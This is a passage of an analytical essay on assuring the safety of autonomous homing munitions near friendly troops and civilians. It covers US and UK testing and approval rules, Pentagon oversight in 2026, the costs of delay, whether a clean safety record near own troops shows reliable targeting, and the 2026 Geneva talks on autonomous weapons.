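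According to the templates, researchers are still studying how to quantify the remaining doubts. In many cases, assessors judge that a doubt no longer matters. That judgement is probably the method's weakest point, because assessors who want the munition approved can make it too early.

### What should end an approval

The straying rate is the figure most likely to prove wrong in service. If own vehicles enter the area in one flight in 100 instead of one in 200, the risk rises to 0.11 per cent and the claim fails. The claim holds up to a rate of about one in 111. If the true rate were one in 200, the chance of three or more strays in the first 100 flights would be only about 1.4 per cent, so three strays would be a reasonable signal to stop and count again.

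A single attack on own troops is harder to interpret. The case allows for up to six attacks on a given vehicle in 10,000 flights, so one attack after several thousand flights wouldn't refute it. But the army should suspend approval until investigators know which sub-claim failed. If the victims had strayed into the area and the munition misidentified them as the enemy, the case already accounted for that kind of accident, but if the munition was 2 kilometres outside its boundary, there is a problem that the jamming trials didn't reveal.

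The templates include one for changes made after deployment, but the York guidance covers only work done before a system enters service. It also leaves out the extra risks of several autonomous systems working together. An army that followed only the York guidance would still need rules for suspending approval and a separate safety argument for launching ten munitions at once.

People can write a safety case without looking hard for danger. The Royal Air Force had one for its Nimrod aircraft when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for some 30 years. People could easily make the same assumption about a homing munition that has made thousands of strikes far from own troops.

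### The American tests and senior review

Many requirements in Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons, would supply parts of an assurance case, though the directive doesn't call for one. Its testing rules apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Testing must be realistic, allow for an enemy who adapts, and include a search for unanticipated behaviour. After the initial operational tests, any change to the system needs further testing to check that it hasn't degraded critical safety features.

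The Department of Defense also requires tests to confirm that developers can reprogram the weapon's algorithms quickly. The requirement is sensible because a fault found in combat needs a quick fix. But each fix makes the earlier trials out of date.

In addition to the testing, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before development, they must verify that the design and the planned way of using the weapon account for "risks to non-targets". Non-targets include civilians and their vehicles as well as own troops, and the directive sets no separate requirement for soldiers. Before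 fielding, the officials must also verify that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, including a missile whose seeker is timed by the crew to switch on over a tank company they have chosen. In his commentary on the 2023 text, Scharre points to a new clause that narrows this exemption by requiring review of a weapon with any autonomous mode. The department must also now document each decision that a weapon doesn't need review.

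Another addition, which Scharre considers particularly consequential, requires a new review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. That could cover a recogniser retrained for a new theatre, but probably not one retrained on last week's images. A series of weekly updates, each too small to require a new review, could eventually produce a recogniser very different from the approved one.

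The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. In its 2012 text, the Department of Defense ruled out waiving the legal review, but the 2023 waiver clause omits that exception. The omission may change little, since other directives also require legal reviews.

Nobody outside the department can say how demanding the review is in practice. Human Rights Watch cites a spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons.

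### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The 2012 directive said that testing, training and doctrine "will ensure" that these weapons function as anticipated. The 2023 version says that the same measures "will provide sufficient confidence" that they do, which Scharre calls "a softer requirement".

Human Rights Watch agrees that the phrase is weaker, and notes that it appears six times in the new text and never in the old. It also reads the sentence as implying that the weapon counts as robust enough once the department has carried out the measures. The group also objects to the new definition of unintended engagements. The old definition covered force that damaged people operators did not intend to target, whereas the new one covers force "against" such people. The old wording clearly covers a soldier wounded by fragments from a correct attack on an enemy tank, but the new wording covers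 him only if his injury counts as an unacceptable level of collateral damage. An official told the group that the change was meant to broaden the definition.

The new wording is more accurate in one respect, because no set of trials can ensure that a munition never attacks its own side. But the change from 2012 is incomplete, since the directive's testing section still begins by stating that its purpose is "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

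But the change does affect how anyone could check whether the department had done what it promised. If measures were supposed to ensure proper functioning, a munition that malfunctioned and killed its own side's troops would show that they had failed. If the standard is confidence, the same accident could happen even when the department had fully complied, because reasonable confidence can turn out to be misplaced. To judge compliance, an outsider would have to examine the evidence that officials had at the time, and the reviews aren't public.

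A published threshold would resolve much of this. Scharre expected that the under secretary's new duty to oversee such thresholds would help settle how safe an autonomous weapon must be.

### The 2024 test manual

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual that took effect that December, gives much more practical instructions for systems that use AI. It divides the data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second. They share the third with testers, to check the finished model consistently. Developers never see the fourth, which testers keep for independent evaluation. This last set must include examples unlike the training data.

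Withholding that last set is a good way to catch a recogniser that has learned the ground instead of the vehicle, provided the testers choose new ground. For the 500-metre case, they could fill the set with images of muddy ambulances and allied vehicles that the developers have never photographed. The manual also allows synthetic images, which make a large set easier to build but the oddities of real vehicles easier to miss.

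The manual requires test plans to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, along with others suited to the mission. None of these three gives a separate error rate for own vehicles, and the manual sets no pass mark for any of them.

It also requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict what a system will do, recognise when it misbehaves and react in time. The user of a homing munition is the launching team, not a patrol on the far side of the boundary, though the patrol may be in more danger. The manual's example of system safety also concerns harm to "users, equipment, or other systems", which seems to leave the patrol out.

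Testing has to continue after fielding, with plans for monitoring the system and detecting drift in its input data. The Department of Defense also wants testers to support returning to an earlier version if a new one causes trouble. The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so weapons directed by large general models, like the one Scout AI demonstrated, are at least partly outside its rules.

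### Named risk owners in Britain

The UK Ministry of Defence published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, usually cited as JSP 936, in November 2024. It covers all AI in defence, from office software to weapons, and requires defence organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees how the organisation applies the ministry's AI principles.

Britain also has an older system of duty holders, which grew out of Haddon-Cave's review. A duty holder is a named officer who is personally accountable for a risk to life and has to show that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. An officer who can't show this passes the risk up to a more senior duty holder. The most senior duty holder is usually the head of a service.

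The system gives exposed soldiers somebody to ask, and makes it harder for a risk to be overlooked as it passes between committees. It doesn't improve the officer's evidence. It is also less useful to allied soldiers, because a Polish patrol near a British munition is unlikely to know who the duty holder is.

### Who accepts the risk for soldiers nearby

In the United States, the senior reviewers approve the weapon, but the directive relies on the system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, and the department's acquisition rules to determine who accepts its residual risk. A programme manager can accept a medium risk. A programme executive officer, who runs a group of programmes, accepts a serious risk, and the service's acquisition executive accepts a high one.

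The 0.06 per cent in the 500-metre case is about one in 1,700. That would be "remote" on the standard's suggested scale, and since the accident could kill, the risk is serious. But 0.06 per cent is the risk to one vehicle. If ten own vehicles are nearby, the chance of the same munition hitting any of them could be as high as 0.6 per cent. That would make the accident "occasional" and the risk high, so the decision would move up a level.

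Before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, a "user representative" must formally agree on the soldiers' behalf. During a test, the representative is the command responsible for the people exposed. When a weapon enters service, the representative is a command or agency chosen to speak for the weapon's users. Soldiers on a test range are therefore represented more directly than soldiers in battle, and an allied unit may not be represented at all.

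These rules also do not give neighbouring units the evidence. The manual calls for "model cards", short documents on what a model can do and where it fails, and the directive requires training for operators and commanders in the weapon's limits. Both are mainly for people who will buy, test or use the weapon, but respondents in the Picatinny surveys, who might be near such weapons without operating them, asked for much the same information.

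Officials have also resisted putting soldiers' views into the testing rules. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the services require test plans to include continuous input from end users. The Navy refused because its policy already directs programmes to work with fleet operators and testers, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*.

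A better arrangement could follow the practice for danger-close air strikes, which require the commander's initials. Before launching, a team could be required to get initials from each unit within 500 metres of the search area, after that unit has seen a one-page summary of the assurance case. This wouldn't cover a lost patrol, but it would move the decision closer to the people who bear the risk.

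### Oversight in 2026

People have to apply all of these rules, and the Pentagon has fewer people to do so than it planned. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 staff to 46, saying that a review had found redundant functions. This office wrote the 2024 manual, and the directive also makes it responsible for judging whether the weapons it oversees have been tested enough to provide "sufficient confidence".

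On 14 October 2026 the GAO reported on how the department applies its six tenets of responsible AI, which include testing and monitoring. The department's Responsible AI Division had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. The council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

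The GAO also questioned officials about ten of more than 300 projects, with uses that included identifying targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, six of the ten had identified risks in using their project in operations. Four said their requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment.

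Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the tenets are optional guidance. The six teams that had found risks may have looked harder than the other four. The answers about monitoring are more worrying for own troops, because the 500-metre case would be useless within months if nobody counted strays or noticed that the recogniser had changed. However, not all ten projects were weapons, and the review doesn't show that anyone has fielded a homing munition without monitoring.

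ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the department agreed with the GAO's two recommendations, to deal with the staffing shortage and to give the council a charter. The department had carried out neither by 22 October.

Meanwhile, this work may grow. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. The new text describes a future role for AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that wars may eventually require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

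### Faster reviews and Project Agincourt

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of counter-drone systems. It doesn't cover munitions that attack ground targets. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Approvers must issue interim or limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported on 10 November that Hegseth had since issued a "corrected copy", apparently of the same memo.

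When two services review the same weapon for the same use, the second review may add only paperwork. For a homing munition, it would be hard to decide whether the weapon and use are the same. A munition moved from desert to forest has the same airframe and software, but its recogniser's old error rates may no longer hold.

The memo also requires an official who rejects a request to sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work, but the summary mentions no matching duty for an official who approves one. A similar rule for homing munitions would give a tired official a reason to approve a request, because approval would take less work.

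Two days later Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, which is to prepare for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. Its two leaders promised in their October letter that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", as quoted by MeriTalk. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the systems will be tested in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. Two months after the launch, the project's leaders issued another memo, which Vincent (2026) describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

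Soldiers have good reason to prefer field tests to briefings. But an exercise supports the 500-metre case only if friendly vehicles enter the search area and somebody records what the munition does. Counting destroyed targets on a range without friendly vehicles would add nothing to the recognition figure. Combat is a worse test, because nobody can safely arrange for an ambulance to stray into the search area. The project's leaders seem to distrust the written case, but they would need it to decide which exercises to run.

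Another worry is that testing may not be independent. A bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would create a robotics command with its own budget and authority over operational testing, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The organisation that wants the weapon would then also evaluate it, but commanders in the Picatinny work needed test results from people with no stake in the outcome.

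### Delay costs lives too

Hegseth argued in a January 2026 speech that the dangers of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", as quoted by KJZZ. Alignment here presumably means how closely an AI system does what people intend. He was talking about national security, but the argument also applies to a single platoon that has to stop an enemy tank without a homing munition.

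Suppose a munition would save two soldiers a month, and testers want six more months. Twelve soldiers would die because of the delay. If the chance of a hidden fault is one in five, and the tests would certainly find it, the delay saves lives on average only if the fault would otherwise kill more than 60 soldiers before the army corrected it. Few plausible faults would kill that many of the army's own soldiers, so the case for fielding the munition without waiting can be strong in the middle of a war. In peacetime the munition saves nobody, so nobody would die because of the delay unless a war began before the tests ended.

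Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, rejects the idea of a trade-off between caution and effectiveness. He told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because testing also teaches operators what a system can and can't do. This is true of a munition that both misses its targets and hits friendly troops, but less so of one that destroys enemy tanks very well and on rare occasions attacks ambulances, a fault that only longer testing would find.

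A better reply is that the army could approve different uses at different times. It could allow the munition at once where no own troops can reach the search area, and withhold the 500-metre approval until it has the evidence on straying and recognition. If nine-tenths of the lives saved come from the distant uses, six months of extra testing would lose 1.2 lives instead of 12, and would be justified if a fault would kill more than six soldiers.

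The nine-tenths figure is a guess. The true share could be much lower, because a platoon about to be overrun needs the munition at close range. Its commander could still request the shot and accept the risk by giving his initials, as he would for a danger-close air strike. But he would have to do so before anyone had measured how often the munition attacks a friendly vehicle that strays into its search area.

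## Does safety near own troops show that target selection is reliable?

A commander who asks for a homing munition close to his own platoon is betting his soldiers' lives on it. This suggests a quick test for anybody who vouches for such a weapon: would you stand near it? If the answer is no, a sceptic may conclude that nobody should use it near civilians either. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Soldiers demand strong evidence when their own lives are at stake.
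2. Own troops are easier to tell apart from the enemy than civilians are, because the army knows where they are and what equipment they have.
3. So if soldiers won't trust a weapon near own troops, nobody should trust it near civilians.

Both premises are true some of the time, and the conclusion can fail even when soldiers have good reasons for refusing.

### What a refusal is evidence of

A platoon about to be overrun may not demand strong evidence, and the cadets in Lushenko's experiment were less demanding than the senior officers.

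A refusal may also show only that the weapon is new to the soldiers. Suppose 10 of the 20 types of munition offered to an army are unsafe near own troops. Soldiers who have never used any of them refuse 9 of the unsafe types and 6 of the safe ones. Of the 15 types they refuse, 60 per cent are unsafe, only slightly more than the 50 per cent among all 20. If, after long experience, they still refuse the 9 unsafe types but only 1 safe one, 90 per cent of the refused types are unsafe. A refusal is therefore much better evidence that a weapon is unsafe when it comes from soldiers who know the weapon.

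The sceptic can repair the argument by leaving out soldiers' feelings and claiming that if the evidence can't support using a munition near own troops, it can't support using it near civilians. This version doesn't need the first premise, but it depends entirely on the second.

### Whether own troops are easier to tell apart

The second premise confuses what an army knows with what a sensor can detect. An army does know far more about its own side than about the enemy. It can photograph and track its own vehicles, fit them with beacons and order them out of an area.

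This knowledge protects own troops only if it reaches the person or machine choosing the target. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, describes a 1994 case in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Two American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on the radar aircraft supporting the patrol had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the fighters from the same aircraft didn't know.

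Own troops often look more like the enemy than civilians do, because they carry rifles, wear helmets and drive armoured vehicles, which most civilians don't. But if enemy fighters wear ordinary clothes and drive pickup trucks, civilians are easier to mistake for them than own troops are.

Civilians can also face more errors in total than own troops, even when each civilian is at lower risk. Suppose a recogniser labels own vehicles "enemy" 5 per cent of the time and civilian cars 0.5 per cent of the time. In an area with 20 own vehicles and 400 civilian cars, it will wrongly label 1 own vehicle and 2 civilian cars "enemy" on average.

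### Weapons that attack only tanks or radars

The argument could drop the second premise as well and rest on fairness. Soldiers have accepted some danger and may gain from the attack, while neither is usually true of civilians, so a risk that is too high for soldiers is also too high for civilians. This seems right when both groups face the same risk, but their risks often differ.

Take a munition that attacks only tanks and is bad at telling one side's tanks from the other's. It mistakes 30 per cent of friendly tanks for enemy ones but only one civilian vehicle in 1,000. With 10 friendly tanks in its search area, it would wrongly designate 3 of them. With 200 cars and tractors there instead, it would designate 0.2. The tank crews would be right to refuse to go near it, and their refusal would be a poor guide to the danger for the village. (People standing beside an enemy tank when the munition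 hits it are still in danger, whatever the recogniser does.)

The International Committee of the Red Cross recommends a similar legal restriction in an August 2026 working paper (ICRC, 2026). It would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", meaning objects, such as tanks, whose purpose is inherently military. The rule would protect civilians and surrendering soldiers on foot from direct attack without requiring a recogniser to judge their intentions. It would do little to protect the crew of a friendly tank, because that tank is as much a military object as an enemy one.

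Why troops refuse to be near the munition matters more than the fact that they refuse. If they stay away because it sometimes flies out of its search area, civilians outside that area have the same reason to worry. But troops may also stay away because they drive the same model of tank as the enemy, which is not a reason for most civilians to worry.

### Why the converse fails

The reverse argument is more tempting to an army or a manufacturer: if soldiers have worked close to a munition for years and it has never hurt them, it must be able to tell targets from everything else.

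Suppose a search area contains 5 enemy trucks, 10 own trucks and 30 civilian trucks. Every own truck carries a beacon that never fails, and a simple monitor blocks any attack on a truck with a beacon. A poor recogniser finds 90 per cent of the enemy trucks but also labels 20 per cent of the other trucks "enemy". A good one finds just as many enemy trucks but mislabels only 1 per cent of the others.

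| Average per flight | Poor recogniser | Good recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy trucks designated | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Civilian trucks designated | 6 | 0.3 |
| Own trucks designated, then blocked | 2 | 0.1 |
| Own trucks attacked | 0 | 0 |
| Civilian share of the targets left to attack | 57% | 6% |

The last two rows show that with the poor recogniser, more than half of the available targets are civilian, yet own troops are as safe as with the good one. After 2,995 flights without an attack on an own truck, testers could make the 0.1 per cent claim for own trucks with either recogniser. Since both would produce the same clean record, it is no evidence of which one is in the munition.

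A boundary can also protect own troops even when target selection is unreliable. If the troops stay outside the search area and a village is inside it, a munition that never crosses the boundary can't hurt the troops, but it may attack anything in the village.

Surrendering soldiers are at even greater risk than villagers. They have no beacon, they are usually inside the search area because their positions were the reason for the attack, and they look almost exactly as they did a minute earlier, when they were lawful targets. Improving the munition's recognition of enemy uniforms would make it more likely to attack them.

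Safety near own troops doesn't show that target selection is reliable, even when that safety doesn't depend on beacons or boundaries. Suppose developers train a recogniser on excellent pictures of every vehicle their army owns, and the munition attacks whatever it doesn't recognise. The software would be applying the "weapons free" rule from the Picatinny questionnaires. The army's own crews could drive safely beneath the munition while it attacked every ambulance, bus and tractor that belonged to somebody else.

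A munition can also have a clean safety record because soldiers distrust it. If they are so afraid of it that they stay 10 kilometres away, it won't hit any of them, and after a year somebody may cite that record to reassure them.

If nobody was hurt at the ALMA demonstration in Sweden, that is evidence that the human-drawn map and the range procedures worked. People could easily mistake it for evidence that the software would not have attacked a farmer's tractor.

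### Which evidence carries over to civilians

Some of the evidence that protects own troops does help others, but only people in the same position relative to the safeguard:

| Evidence gathered for own troops | Use for civilians and surrendering soldiers |
|---|---|
| The munition stays inside its boundary | Protects those outside it, not those inside |
| The search ends on time | Protects those who arrive afterwards |
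| Beacons block attacks | None, since they have no beacons |
| Units leave the area when warned | None, unless the warning reaches them and they can leave |
| Error rate on own vehicles with beacons switched off | Some, for vehicles that the recogniser treats in the same way |
| Error rates on civilian vehicles, civilians and people surrendering, with no safeguard active | Direct evidence, in similar conditions |

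The fifth row is easy to over-read, because a recogniser that spares unmarked friendly trucks may not spare a school bus, even though the bus looks much less like an enemy truck. A recogniser can confuse objects that a person would easily tell apart. Cummings shows a deep-learning program that misidentified a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine when they were tipped into unusual poses, and points out that such poses are common on a battlefield. A recogniser trained on images of friendly trucks from every side may not have been trained on any of a bus in a ditch.

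A log of blocked attacks, or of targets that operators reject, would be better evidence than the casualty record. In the truck example, the poor recogniser would encounter own trucks 1,000 times in 100 flights, and the monitor would block about 200 attacks. The log would show an error rate of about 20 per cent even though the casualty record would be perfect.

To check that the seeker doesn't select civilians, testers would have to fly it, without a warhead, over buses, tractors, people carrying tools and volunteers with their hands up. This might also take more trials than checking that it is safe near own troops, because there may be so many civilians. With 30 civilian trucks in the area, an error rate of 1 per cent per truck means a wrong designation in roughly one flight out of four. To reduce that to an average of one wrong designation in 100 flights, the error rate would have to be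 about one in 3,000 per truck. Showing a rate that low with 95 per cent statistical confidence takes about 9,000 independent encounters without an error.

### Cummings's case for certification

Cummings would make tests like these a condition of using the weapon. She proposes "meaningful human certification" in place of the "meaningful human control" that critics of autonomous weapons often demand. She considers "meaningful human control" too vague to be useful, since it could mean anything from launching the weapon to watching it until impact.

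Under her proposal, people would first certify that a target is legitimate and set the conditions for attacking it. Manufacturers and the armed services that buy from them would then have to show, through objective and rigorous testing, that the weapon can identify and attack that target better than humans would in similar circumstances. She also wants to end the American policy of indemnifying manufacturers against battlefield accidents, which would give them a financial reason to look for failures.

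Cummings thinks weapons already meet the standard for fixed, well-mapped targets such as buildings and bridges. She cites the Tomahawk cruise missile, which compares the ground below with stored maps and doesn't use machine learning. In 2019 she thought recognisers fell far short of the standard for moving or unexpected targets. If they ever meet it, she argues, armed forces will be obliged to use them.

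The first layer can fail even when the weapon works correctly. In May 1999 an American GPS-guided bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The bomb hit the coordinates people had given it, so no test of the bomb would have prevented the mistake.

Cummings herself raises a more serious difficulty, which is that engineers don't know how to test these systems for possible errors or predict when a recogniser will make one. Until they do, her standard amounts to a ban on autonomous attacks against moving targets, which a manufacturer could lift by producing the evidence. It seems reasonable to put that burden on the manufacturer. However, the evidence would have to compare the weapon with humans separately for each group at risk, because a weapon could beat human gunners overall by being excellent with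 tanks while attacking more buses than they do.

### Unpredictability and human control

Passing a safety test may not be enough to show that target selection is reliable. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) studied 24 loitering munitions acquired by at least 16 states, and the use of such weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Manufacturers advertise most of these munitions as requiring an operator's approval for each strike. But Bode and Watts argue that sensor-based targeting, on aircraft that fly further and for longer, has made it less predictable where, when and against whom force is used. This could make human control "more nominal than meaningful".

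An artillery observer doesn't know exactly where a shell will land, but knows roughly which people a stray shell could hit and can look for them before firing. A munition that searches 9 square kilometres might attack anywhere in that area. Even if its recogniser has passed Cummings's test and never mistakes anything else for an enemy tank, the munition may attack a tank parked beside a clinic. The law of war requires an attacker to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and a launching team can't weigh that harm if it doesn't know where the target will be.

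Cummings can answer that people who make a final check of a target often get it wrong, as the F-15 pilots did. Bode and Watts still want to keep real-time human assessment of each target. The disagreement is partly about how much that final check is worth. Bode and Watts's study can't settle it, because its main findings include no error rates to compare with a human's.

Bode and Watts's other recommendations depend less on agreement about human judgement. They want limits on how long and over what area such munitions can operate, and no autonomous use in populated places. These restrictions would give civilians a boundary similar to the one that protects own troops, although civilians can't report their positions to the launching team. Bode and Watts would also ban machine learning from targeting. In 2023 they found references to AI for only two of the 24 munitions, the Russian Lancet-3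 and the Turkish Kargu-2, but the ban would now exclude the ALMA drone and most of the recognisers that armies are testing.

### The Geneva text of September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 5 September 2026 its 128 member states agreed by consensus on a non-binding text that could lead to international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

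An automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, from a preparatory meeting the following week, includes the chair's summary of the text. According to the chair's summary, the text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that humanitarian law applies, and requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance. It also lists ways to reduce risk, based on a requirement that the weapon's use and expected effects "can be understood".

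An earlier draft would have required states to ensure that a system is actually understood. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained two days before the text was adopted that actual understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new draft only required states to ensure that a system can be understood. This matters to anyone near the weapon because a good manual could satisfy the new wording even if the launching team had never opened it.

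The late changes also removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The group blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Cummings cares most about reliability, and Bode and Watts about predictability, so the new text gives little support to either proposal. In another United Nations transcript, Australia asks for the word "realistic" to be restored before "simulations", because realistic simulations help to justify confidence in a system. A simulation in which every civilian vehicle is clean and upright would justify very little confidence.

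States that accepted the text don't agree on what it requires. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the text's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and shouldn't be read as requiring constant human control. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

### The November review conference

The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.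 The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in a General Assembly committee, in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

Support on that scale isn't enough to secure a treaty, because the convention works by consensus and a few states can block an agreement. Existing humanitarian law still applies to these weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out. But a treaty under the convention is unlikely before late 2028, and the American army wants its autonomous fires before then. Until there is a treaty, each government will decide whether to measure how often its munitions mistake a bus for a target, and it may have little reason to do so if they are already safe near its own soldiers.
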